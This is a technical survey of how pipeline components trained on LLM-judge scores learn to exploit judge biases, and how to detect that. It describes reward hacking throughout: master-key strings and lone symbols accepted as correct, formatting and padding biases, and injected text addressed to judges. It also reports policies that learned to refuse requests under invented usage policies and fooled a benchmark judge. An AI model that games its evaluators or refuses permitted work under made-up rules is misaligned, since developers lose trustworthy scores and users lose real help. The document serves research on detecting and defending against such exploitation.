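# Prompt rewriters, retrievers and planners trained on LLM judges' scores: how they exploit judge biases, and how to tell

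## Pipelines, upstream components and LLM judges

Many AI systems are pipelines, in which one language model's output becomes another's input. An early part, the upstream component, may rewrite the user's request, write a search query, select documents or draw up a plan. A later part, the downstream model, turns that material into the answer the user sees. Developers can train an upstream component by rewarding it for good results. When no rule can define a good result, they often have another language model, an LLM judge, score the results. But judges make systematic mistakes, and a component trained on their scores can learn to trigger those mistakes instead of doing its job. Researchers have documented this fairly well for prompts and search queries, and much less for retrievers and planners.

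### One request, from question to score

Suppose a user types "my basil keeps dying" into a gardening assistant. A prompt rewriter, here a small language model, turns the complaint into a fuller instruction to explain the usual reasons potted basil dies indoors, how to tell them apart, and what to do about each. The downstream model receives that instruction and writes the answer. During training, a judge receives the user's question and the answer and returns a score, say 7 out of 10. The training program then uses the score to adjust the rewriter's weights, making similar rewrites more or less likely. The downstream model and the judge are frozen, meaning their weights don't change.

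If the assistant searches first, a query writer produces something like "potted basil wilting indoors causes", a retriever picks five web pages, and the downstream model answers from them. A planner would instead list steps for the downstream model: ask how often the user waters, rule out cold draughts, then advise. In the simplest setup, developers train one of these parts and freeze the rest.

Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, built a pipeline almost identical to the first of these. Their upstream component writes a preamble, extra instructions that a frozen model receives with the question, and a frozen judge scores the resulting answer from 1 to 10. They meant it as an attack on judges, but their reasons for training the upstream component would appeal to an honest developer too. The component can be much smaller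 than the model it steers (8 billion parameters against 70 billion in one of their pipelines), so training takes less compute, and the frozen model keeps its abilities. A person can inspect the preambles because they are text. One trained component can also serve several models. Some models are available only through a company's interface, so an outsider can change only the prompt.

### What an LLM judge is

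An LLM judge is a language model instructed to evaluate something. It may be an ordinary chat model with a suitable prompt or a model trained further for the purpose. Judges usually take one of four forms.

In the simplest setup, an LLM judge scores a single answer. With a template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge writes some reasoning and then gives a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A judge can also compare two answers and name the better one or declare a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of LLM judges, describes the trade-off. Single scores can miss small differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes. Comparisons are steadier, but their number grows with the square of the number of answers, so eight answers make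 28 pairs.

If a task has a known correct answer, giving it to the judge as a reference helps a good deal. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to mathematics questions, it passed wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials without a reference answer and in 3 of 20 with one. Today's judges are far stronger at mathematics, but they can still be exploited even when they have a reference. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied judges that were given reference answers and found several that accepted a lone opening brace as correct on a large share of problems.

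The last form is the rubric, a written list of criteria for the judge to apply. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprints one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its first criterion is that the response contains exactly five, which a short program could nearly check. A later criterion is that the language is engaging and stimulates curiosity, and whether a response meets it depends entirely on the judge. Rubrics and references can also be combined with the other forms. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) treats both as additions to a basic comparison of two answers.

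### Why developers use a judge as the reward

Some upstream components can be trained without an LLM judge. If a dataset records which document answers each query, the developer can run the query and check where that document ranks in the results. *Rethinking On-policy Optimization for Query Augmentation* (2025) describes rewards of this type, computed from a fixed retriever's results and a set of relevance labels. In *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026), for example, the reward falls from 2 to 1 as the right document drops from first place to tenth, falls from 1 to 0 between ranks 11 and 100, and is zero beyond that.

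Nobody has such labels for basil advice. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that rule-based checkers need an accessible correct answer. Many tasks have none. People could rate the answers, but Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs at least $1, and sometimes more than $10, while an AI verdict costs less than one cent. The difference matters because training requires many verdicts. Each main run in Lyu and colleagues' study used 76,800, even though the policy had only 1.5 billion parameters. At Lambert's prices, those verdicts would cost at least $76,800 from people and less than $800 from an LLM judge.

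As early as 2023, GPT-4 as a judge agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out over thousands of scores, but a consistent error does not, so training can move a system toward the outputs that the error favors.

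### How the score changes the component

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the "policy") produces an output, something scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This repeats many times and requires no examples of correct outputs. In the basil pipeline, the policy is the rewriter and its output is the rewritten prompt. The downstream model and the judge together turn that prompt into a score. The algorithm uses only the score, so it also reinforces prompts that score well for bad reasons.

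Several of the experiments in this field use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of outputs for the same input and rewards each one relative to the others. Suppose the rewriter produces four versions of the basil prompt and the resulting answers score 6, 6, 7 and 9. The average is 7, so training makes the version that scored 9 more likely and the two that scored 6 less likely, and the 7 has no effect. (GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores, which matters later.) Because only differences within the group count, a judge that raises every score by the same amount does no harm here, but one that gives two extra points to one style of answer rewards the rewriter for prompts that produce that style.

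Some studies use GRPO. Alazraki and colleagues instead adapted an algorithm that works on two preambles at a time but, like GRPO, learns from differences between scores.

Prompt optimization changes a component's instructions, not its weights. A developer or program tries different wordings, runs the pipeline with each on a batch of example requests, and keeps the wording that gets the highest score from the judge. The result is usually one fixed prompt for all requests, whereas a trained rewriter writes a new prompt for each. Like training, this search favors whatever raises the judge's score, so it can also exploit the judge's biases.

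### Telling improvement from exploitation

The training judge is the judge whose scores drive the optimization. Checking whether those scores reflect real quality requires a gold measure, which is the best available independent measure of that quality. It can be exact-match accuracy for tasks with right answers, or ratings by people who do not know which system wrote each output. Exploitation, also called reward hacking, occurs when optimization raises the training judge's score but not the gold measure.

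The numbers below are invented. In each case, the component starts with scores of 6.0 from the training judge and 5.5 on the gold measure, both out of 10.

| After training | Training judge | Gold measure | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 7.5 (+1.5) | 7.0 (+1.5) | Real improvement |
| Component B | 8.0 (+2.0) | 5.2 (−0.3) | Exploitation |
| Component C | 8.0 (+2.0) | 6.3 (+0.8) | A mixture |

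Someone who saw only the training judge's column would rank B and C equally, both above A. C is probably the awkward case in practice, because the system did improve and its developers have reason to be pleased, but 1.2 points of its 2.0-point gain are not real. That figure assumes that a point means the same on both scales, which it often doesn't.

The half-point by which the judge exceeded the gold measure at the outset is ordinary leniency rather than exploitation, because optimization didn't produce it. Lyu and colleagues define exploitation in a way that excludes this initial leniency. They count answers that the judge accepts but a hidden rule-based checker marks wrong, and they call a pattern exploitation only if, at two consecutive evaluations, the share of such answers for that pattern is at least five percentage points higher than at the start of training.

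Exploiting a judge also differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones under the same metric. A component that exploits a judge may still do well on new examples when the same judge grades them, so testing on new questions alone will not reveal the problem.

Gold measures are expensive, so many studies instead use a held-out judge, which is one that was not used in training. This check is useful but weaker, because two language models can miss the same flaws.

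### Some history: optimizing against an imperfect reward

Over-optimization was a concern before LLM judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it for reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human ratings cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, then optimized language models against the proxies while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. They expressed the amount of optimization as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from where they began. When they drew *n* answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest, the gold score followed *d*(α − β*d*), with α and β depending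 on the proxy. That curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, beyond which harder selection makes the answers worse. They chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning the curve was *d*(α − β log *d*), which also rises and then falls. They interpreted the gap between the proxy and gold scores as an indication of how far the model has exploited the proxy.

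Training against an LLM judge can also raise the training score while the gold score falls. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a 120-billion-parameter model as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When the smaller judges scored immediately, the policies trained on them scored higher with the training judge and then lower with the gold judge. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the policies earned very high gold scores, but reading the outputs showed that they had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. This also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge of a public benchmark, where an 8-billion-parameter model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. So a "gold" score from a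 language model deserves some suspicion too. A conventional test of the judges would not have given much warning either, because after fine-tuning the two kinds differed much less in how well they agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a partial answer to how far one can safely optimize against a reward model. It finds that the real gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, whichever is smaller. Optimizing further than the data can support risks making things worse, and adding data helps slowly, since a hundredfold increase adds only 4.6 to the logarithm. The result does not carry over directly to an off-the-shelf judge with a prompt, because nobody can say how many comparisons its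 scores are based on.

### What the judge gets to read

Pipelines also differ in whether the judge reads the component's own output or only the final answer that the component influenced. This difference affects almost everything about how the component exploits the judge's biases.

A LinkedIn system is an example of the first arrangement. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation*, trained a small model to read a member's profile and write a short job-search query. The training judge reads the profile and the query, applies a five-part rubric and gives a score from 1 to 5. No search takes place during scoring, so a query could in principle satisfy the rubric and still bring up useless jobs.

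In the pipeline of Alazraki and colleagues, the judge reads the question and the final answer but never the preamble. The component that writes the preamble can therefore affect the score only through the frozen model's answer. This limits its options, since the frozen model will not produce some texts that would fool the judge. However, the preamble can be odd without penalty, and the answer, which still comes from an unaltered model, tends to look like that model's usual output. Human evaluators in that study rarely flagged the answers. In the LinkedIn arrangement, an exploit has to appear in the query, where a person or a simple rule has a chance of catching it.

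The same type of component can be scored in different ways. One developer may have a judge score a planner's plan itself, and another may score only the result of carrying it out.

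## Known biases and loopholes of LLM judges

Researchers can test a judge for weaknesses before anyone trains a model on its scores. They take a fixed set of inputs, change something that should not affect the verdict, and count how often the verdict changes. Judges favor certain surface features, such as headings, and some accept answers with no content. Text addressed to the judge can also change its verdict. The best judges of 2026 lack several of the older biases but still have some.

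### How researchers measure a bias

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes biases from judgment errors. A judge is biased when something irrelevant to the task changes its verdict. A judge that accepts "the square root of 36 is 7" may just be bad at arithmetic, which the paper calls a judgment error. Its benchmark covers twelve biases. Seven concern the surface of an answer: length, citations, attractive formatting, confident wording, agreement with the user, emotional tone and concrete-looking detail. Two concern the text around the answers, such as a claim that most people prefer one of them. The rest concern the order of the answers and mentions of gender or race.

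To test the surface biases, they took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. A language model added the feature being tested to the worse answer and removed it from the better one, and a stronger model helped discard pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better. They then ran 18 judges and counted how many initially correct verdicts became wrong.

Some of the changes in that count are noise, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, corrected for this by sending each original prompt twice. If a judge changes 26 verdicts in 100 when a cue appears and 10 in 100 when the original prompt is repeated, they attribute 16 to the cue. The correction matters most for good judges. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the altered pairs turned 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's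 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so some of its apparent bias is probably noise. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, which shows a clear bias toward the worse answer.

### Preferences for surface features

Lukassen and colleagues ran nine known bias tests, plus three of their own, on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026 (Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol). Every judge compared two answers and was told to ignore their order, length and the names of the assistants. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 changed in the tests, minus the number that changed when the same comparison was repeated.

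| Change to the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 |
| Attribute the worse answer to a famous model | 10 | 6 | 1–6 |
| Pad the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 |
| Pad the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 |
| Add an invented citation to the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9–32 |
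| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |
| Rewrite either answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |

Position bias, the best known of these biases, has almost disappeared from the newest judges but persists in some slightly older ones. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how far 21 judges departed from choosing each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.002 and Qwen 3 8B by 0.192, which means Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (off by 0.125) also gave nearly the same verdicts on every rerun, so a developer who checked only for consistency would have thought them excellent. An upstream component can gain little from position bias, because it doesn't choose where its answer appears and a developer can cancel the effect by showing the judge the answers in both orders.

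The effects of padding and citations have reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while the 2026 judges penalize it and also tend to mark down an answer with an invented citation, which is why their verdicts change so often when the cue is added to the better answer. Not all of this is clearly bias. Some of the citations were implausible, and a reader might reasonably distrust an answer that included one. The emotional rewrites have a similar problem, since an angry explanation of a discount ("Do I have to spell it out for you?") is arguably a worse explanation. A component trained on such a judge would learn to avoid padding and fake sources, which is mostly what a developer wants. It could also learn to remove real sources or a warm tone if the judge penalizes those too, but this study didn't test real sources.

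Length produces the most contradictory results, so a developer can't assume which way a judge leans without testing it. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges, but they used ordinary pairs of answers, in which length and quality can vary together. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, separated the two by expanding answers to about 2.8 times their length without improving them. Each judge's score was the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, a strong preference for padding, while GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the short version (−0.12). In the benchmark of Zhou and colleagues, lengthening the worse answer overturned 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 31% of o4-mini's.

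Layout may be the easiest bias for a prompt rewriter to exploit, because the rewriter only has to add a request for headings and bullet points. Soumik gave five judges the same content as plain prose and with markdown formatting. On the same scale, from −1 to +1, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. People might also find formatted text easier to read, so Soumik asked two annotators about 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The check was small, but the gap is large. Among the twelve biases Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did worst on attractive formatting, at 22%. Lukassen and colleagues didn't test layout, so there is no matching figure for their 2026 judges.

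Judges can also favor text that resembles their own. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports a "paradigm bias", in which judges favor or mark down answers from models that generate text the same way they do, whether word by word or by refining a whole passage (diffusion). Soumik found that judges choosing between Gemini's and Claude's answers did not reliably prefer those from their own model family. In a pipeline, the frozen downstream model writes every answer, so a component could exploit this preference only by prompting that model to write in the judge's style.

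Controls matter when testing judges for identity bias. When Zhou and colleagues added a statement such as "I am a woman" to the better answer, 9% to 19% of the correct verdicts of their four strongest general-purpose judges became wrong. Statements about race made somewhat more verdicts wrong. Lukassen and colleagues instead attached identity notes outside the answers and compared them with a neutral note ("software engineer"). Among the 2026 judges, the identity notes changed at most 2% of verdicts, about as many as the neutral note did. Some of the effect Zhou and colleagues found may therefore be a reaction to an out-of-place sentence.

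### An automated search for unlisted biases

All these tests start from a written list of biases, but a component in training has no such list. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for new biases. It starts with seven known ones, and a "teacher" model rewrites the wrong answers in a dataset so that each displays one of them. The judge under study then compares the pairs of answers and explains its choices. When the judge chooses wrongly, the program prompts it to elaborate on its reasoning. The teacher uses these explanations to identify the tendencies behind the errors, and merges duplicates. It then rewrites the wrong answers in a second dataset to display each new candidate bias, and the program keeps those that raise the judge's error rate. The cycle runs up to four times.

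The search kept between 14 and 48 biases per judge on seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. These included preferences for novel information and for answers that match the source text word for word. Errors rose by 6.9 percentage points on average. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models had fewer biases (48 at 1.5 billion parameters, 27 at 7 billion and 19 at 14 billion).

These counts are probably too high, because a candidate passed if it raised the error rate at all. Length also complicates the results. On another dataset, the rewritten answers raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but the rate fell to 27.9% when Lai and colleagues cut the answers back to roughly their original length. They take the remaining 3 points as evidence of something beyond length. That seems fair, but cutting the text also removes some of whatever triggered the bias, so the test can't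 show how much of the other 18.5 points is due to length.

They then built a harder benchmark from ten biases found in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They generated 6,200 altered pairs, kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B judged wrongly in both orders, and cut these to 1,178 after human checks. GPT-4o chose wrongly on 74.7% of the final pairs, and four of the five strong models tested did no better than chance. The fifth, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was wrong on 20.4%. Because the team selected pairs that a model had already judged wrongly, these rates don't estimate how often judges fail on ordinary answers, but they show that weaknesses found in a small judge can carry over to much larger ones.

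### Worthless answers marked correct

A preference for headings shifts a score a little, but some judges give full marks to answers with no substance. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this when a training run collapsed. They were training a model to answer questions. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was given the question, a reference answer and the model's response, and replied YES or NO. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy quickly diverged from its starting point. The model had learned to write only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept replying YES.

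The team then tested ten such strings, which they call "master keys". Four are a blank space, a period, a comma and a colon. The others are "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each string as the answer to questions from five datasets, so every YES from a judge is a false positive. Two datasets cover general reasoning and three cover mathematics, from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad problems. The table gives each judge's average false-positive rate across all strings and datasets, and its highest rate for any one string on any one dataset.

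| Judge | Average (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge (specialized) | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier (specialized) | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM (specialized) | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM-32B (repaired) | 0.8 | 5.4 |
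| Master-RM-7B (repaired) | 0.1 | 2.9 |

The averages hide large differences between strings and problem sets. General-Verifier rejected a period almost every time but accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of the olympiad problems. Claude Sonnet 4's worst case was a blank space, which it accepted on 57.7% of the problems in a high-school mathematics set. The team also found new strings by searching for phrases with similar meanings. One of them, "mental process", fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of the grade-school problems.

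To train a judge that resists master keys, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples to the 160,000 labelled ones behind Multi-sub RM, an existing judge. They had GPT-4o mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions from the existing data, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled it NO. A typical sentence states that solving the problem requires finding two sets and their intersection. None of the sentences matched a test string. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on the combined data. The 7-billion-parameter version accepted almost no master keys, agreed with human verdicts as well as GPT-4o did (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and scored 94.5% on a public test of answer checking.

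The added fragments explain only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, trained from the same base model on the original 160,000 examples, already had an average rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the base model. The fragments mostly removed the remaining bad cases, such as an 11.5% rate for a blank space on one dataset. The repair also targets only one kind of worthless answer, so a judge that resists these ten strings may still be fooled by something else a policy finds.

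### Rule-based and model-based verifiers

When answers have a fixed form, developers can use a program instead of a judge to compare each answer with the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines the weaknesses of both approaches in mathematics. When three popular rule-based verifiers accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time. But they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, because a program may fail to match equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, and on a set of general science questions one verifier accepted only 47% of correct answers.

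The team therefore checked answers with rules first and used a language model to re-check only those the rules rejected. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, adding an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second checker raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%.

Fine-tuning the checker raised its precision on a fixed set of difficult cases from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%, but it did worse when used in training. After about 450 steps the reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers began to fall, and the run eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish. Even the best checkpoint reached only 55.6%, so most of the gain was lost despite the checker's higher accuracy.

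Huang and colleagues tested several checkers on 471 problems with 13 kinds of deceptive answer. Checkers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict were often easy to fool. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, accepted answers consisting of a lone symbol 30% of the time. The two xVerify models, which a separate team had trained to output a verdict directly, accepted at most about 1% of any of the six kinds of answer that the paper highlights. A training run with the larger xVerify model showed no exploitation, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that writing out reasoning gives a checker more opportunities to be misled. However, their checkers only had to match an answer against a reference, so the results may not apply to judges that have no reference, such as a judge of gardening advice.

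### Text that addresses the judge

An answer can also contain a message for the judge. The deceptive answers in the same study included openings in which the writer claims to know that the answer is correct, and "prompt injections", which try to replace the judge's instructions. The fine-tuned checker accepted 35% of the false claims and 16% of the injections. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 30% of the false claims and 35% of the injections, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.3% of the false claims and none of the injections.

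These models are old by the standards of late 2026. The closest evidence on newer ones comes from Lukassen and colleagues, who tested a bare sentence claiming that, say, 90% of people prefer the worse answer. It changed at most 6% of the 2026 judges' verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote in one explanation that popularity is no measure of accuracy. Such a crude appeal probably gains little from a current frontier judge. The refusals described earlier, which cited invented usage policies, are a more elaborate appeal, and they did fool GPT-4.1. Optimization produced those refusals, which were not on any fixed list of test phrases.

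### Stronger and reasoning judges

Stronger judges are less biased overall. In the benchmark of Zhou and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi K2 reversed 10% to 12% of their correct verdicts when the pairs were altered, compared with 22% for Qwen3-8B and 35% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Judges that other teams had fine-tuned for evaluation did worse than most general models, at 24% to 42%.

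Zhou and colleagues credit reasoning for the robustness of the first three models. Kimi K2's result weakens that explanation, because the version they tested doesn't reason at length yet almost matches o4-mini. Reasoning seems to help with position bias, where Kimi K2 lost 25% of its correct verdicts and the reasoning models lost 8% to 10%. But two of the reasoning models did worse than Kimi K2 on length bias, with DeepSeek-R1 losing 23% and o4-mini 31%, compared with Kimi K2's 13%. Norman and colleagues predicted that three reasoning judges would all show a position bias below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, worse than the much older GPT-4o.

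With worthless answers, however, Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 judges best balanced accuracy and resistance at 7 to 14 billion parameters, and that false positives rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average false-positive rate from 67% to 51%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 13% to 40%. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked far better on mathematics, cutting the 72-billion-parameter model's rate on grade-school problems from 88% to zero, but many other tasks can't be judged without the question.

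The prompt may also explain why two studies got such different results for Qwen2.5-72B. The model accepted two-thirds of the master keys in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, but only 0.4% of the lone symbols in those by Huang and colleagues. A false-positive rate applies to a judge with a particular prompt, so a developer who changes the wording has to measure the rate again.

Accuracy also doesn't predict how well a judge resists these alterations. Zhou and colleagues compared two reward models that were each right on 83% of unaltered pairs. The alterations overturned 11% of one model's correct verdicts and 23% of the other's.

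### What fixed tests leave out

Fixed tests show what a judge would accept, but a component in training can exploit a flaw only if it produces outputs that trigger it. Huang and colleagues' off-the-shelf and fine-tuned checkers accepted lone symbols at similar rates (24% and 30%), yet the policy exploited only the fine-tuned one. They suspect the policy was too weak to find the off-the-shelf checker's flaws. Lyu and colleagues study which loopholes get found, and also count how often the policy already produces a pattern before training.

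Most of these tests also count changed verdicts, so they can miss smaller effects that matter in training. Lukassen and colleagues found some of these effects in typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 LLM judges, which makes them attractive as a source of rewards. Under four of the cues, the typical model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of the prompts. With GRPO, a shift of that size can decide which output in a group gets reinforced. All of these comparisons also used pairs, so they provide little evidence about judges that score one answer at a time.

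A prompt rewriter also has to work through the frozen model. It would need an unusual instruction to make that model write "Thought process:" and stop, but it can easily ask for headings.

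## How training finds a judge's loophole through another model

A prompt rewriter can learn a judge's preferences from only a score for each prompt it writes, without access to the judge or the answer being scored.

### The objective

The upstream component π reads the user's input *x* and produces a text *u*, such as a prompt or a plan. The frozen model *M* turns *x* and *u* into an answer *y*, which the judge gives a score *R*(*x*, *y*). Training adjusts π to raise the average score:

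*J*(π) = E[*R*(*x*, *y*)], with *u* drawn from π(*u* | *x*) and *y* drawn from *M*(*y* | *x*, *u*)

E is the average over training inputs, the component's outputs and the frozen model's answers. Alazraki and colleagues use this objective for their preamble generator.

*RLHF* (2025), a survey of training methods, gives a version for a trained rewriter in front of a fixed model and requires the KL divergence between the pipeline's answers and a reference model's answers to stay below a set value. Alazraki and colleagues also penalize KL divergence, but they measure it on the preambles instead of the answers. A limit on the answers probably restrains exploitation more directly, because an ordinary phrase such as "use headings" can add little to a penalty on the prompt and still change the layout of every answer.

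A basic reinforcement learning method raises *J* by moving the component's weights along an estimate of this gradient:

∇*J* = E[*R*(*x*, *y*) ∇ log π(*u* | *x*)]

The term ∇ log π(*u* | *x*) is the change in weights that makes *u* more likely, so the method reinforces each *u* in proportion to the score of the answer it led to. GRPO first subtracts the group's average from each score. The formula contains no gradient of the frozen model or the judge, so the training program needs only the text *u* and the score.

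The judge's score is *R* = *Q* + *B*, where *Q* is the score the answer deserves and *B* is the judge's bias. Suppose a plain rewrite of the basil complaint leads to answers that score 6 on average. A second rewrite also asks how to tell overwatering from cold, which makes the answers half a point better, so they score 6.5. A third asks for headings and a confident tone instead. Compared with the first, it leaves *Q* unchanged but adds 1.2 to *B*, so its answers score 7.2. Training favors the third rewrite, so the component learns to ask for headings even though it was never shown an answer that contains them.

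Training also favors an instruction that gains a little on every input over a trick that works on a single question, because the trick can rarely be used again. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) analyzes a related effect in models that write the answers themselves. Training amplifies a wrong answer that the verifier accepts on many prompts, but suppresses one that it accepts on only a few, because that answer loses on all the others. A request for headings suits almost any question, so it is the kind of exploit that training would amplify.

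### The routes open to an upstream component

An upstream component can raise the score in at least five ways without doing its job better. The examples are invented and use the gardening assistant.

| Route | What the component produces | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the answer's style | "Use headings and bullet points, and don't hedge." | The advice stays the same, but its layout and tone raise the score. |
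| Supply the answer | "Explain that the basil is dying from overwatering." | The downstream model repeats the component's guess. |
| Change the task | "Write a complete guide to growing basil." | The answer is thorough but doesn't diagnose the user's plant. |
| Choose convincing evidence | Five pages that paraphrase the same blog post | The sources seem to agree, so the answer sounds certain. |
| Copy text the judge likes | A search query that repeats the user's complaint word for word | A judge that reads the query finds it faithful, but the search is no better. |

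**Style.** This route asks the least of the component, since a request for headings is enough to exploit the layout preferences described earlier.

**Supplying the answer.** Two teams have seen this in training, though both based the reward mostly on whether answers were correct, not on a judge's opinion. In *GPS*, Batorski and Swoboda (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a separate prompt for each problem, which a frozen model then answered. The prompt writer could see the problem, so it could solve it and put the solution in the prompt. On 2,000 new mathematics problems, these leaked solutions did more harm the larger the frozen model was (7, 32 or 72 billion parameters), presumably because a strong model loses its advantage when it accepts a weaker model's answer. One of their remedies was to test some prompts on other problems of the same kind, where a leaked answer is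 useless.

Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, had the same problem with a 4-billion-parameter query rewriter. To discourage leaked answers, they penalized any rewrite that made the correct answer much easier to predict than the original question did. Without the penalty, validation accuracy rose quickly and then declined late in training. For the smallest frozen model, removing the penalty lowered final accuracy slightly, from 61.6% to 59.4% on one set of mathematics problems and from 54.4% to 53.8% on another. But an accuracy reward favors a leaked answer only if the final answer is right. A judge with no reference answer may also reward a wrong answer that the downstream model defends well, so leaking answers is probably more dangerous with an LLM judge.

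A rewrite can change the question without looking suspicious. In an example from Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, their rewriter turns a question about the number of vertical asymptotes of *y* = 2/(*x*² + *x* − 6) into a question about how many values of *x* make the denominator zero. Both have the answer 2. If the numerator were *x* − 2, the rewritten question would still have the answer 2, but the graph would have only one vertical asymptote, because *x* − 2 cancels. A judge can notice such a change only if it reads the user's original question.

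A reranker reorders retrieved documents before the downstream model reads them, and some developers train it on the quality of the final answer. *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a good reason to do this. For the question "Who discovered penicillin?", a short timeline entry may help the model more than a long historical article that a standard reranker would put first. But if an LLM judge scores the answers, training also rewards the reranker for favoring documents that lead to answers the judge overrates.

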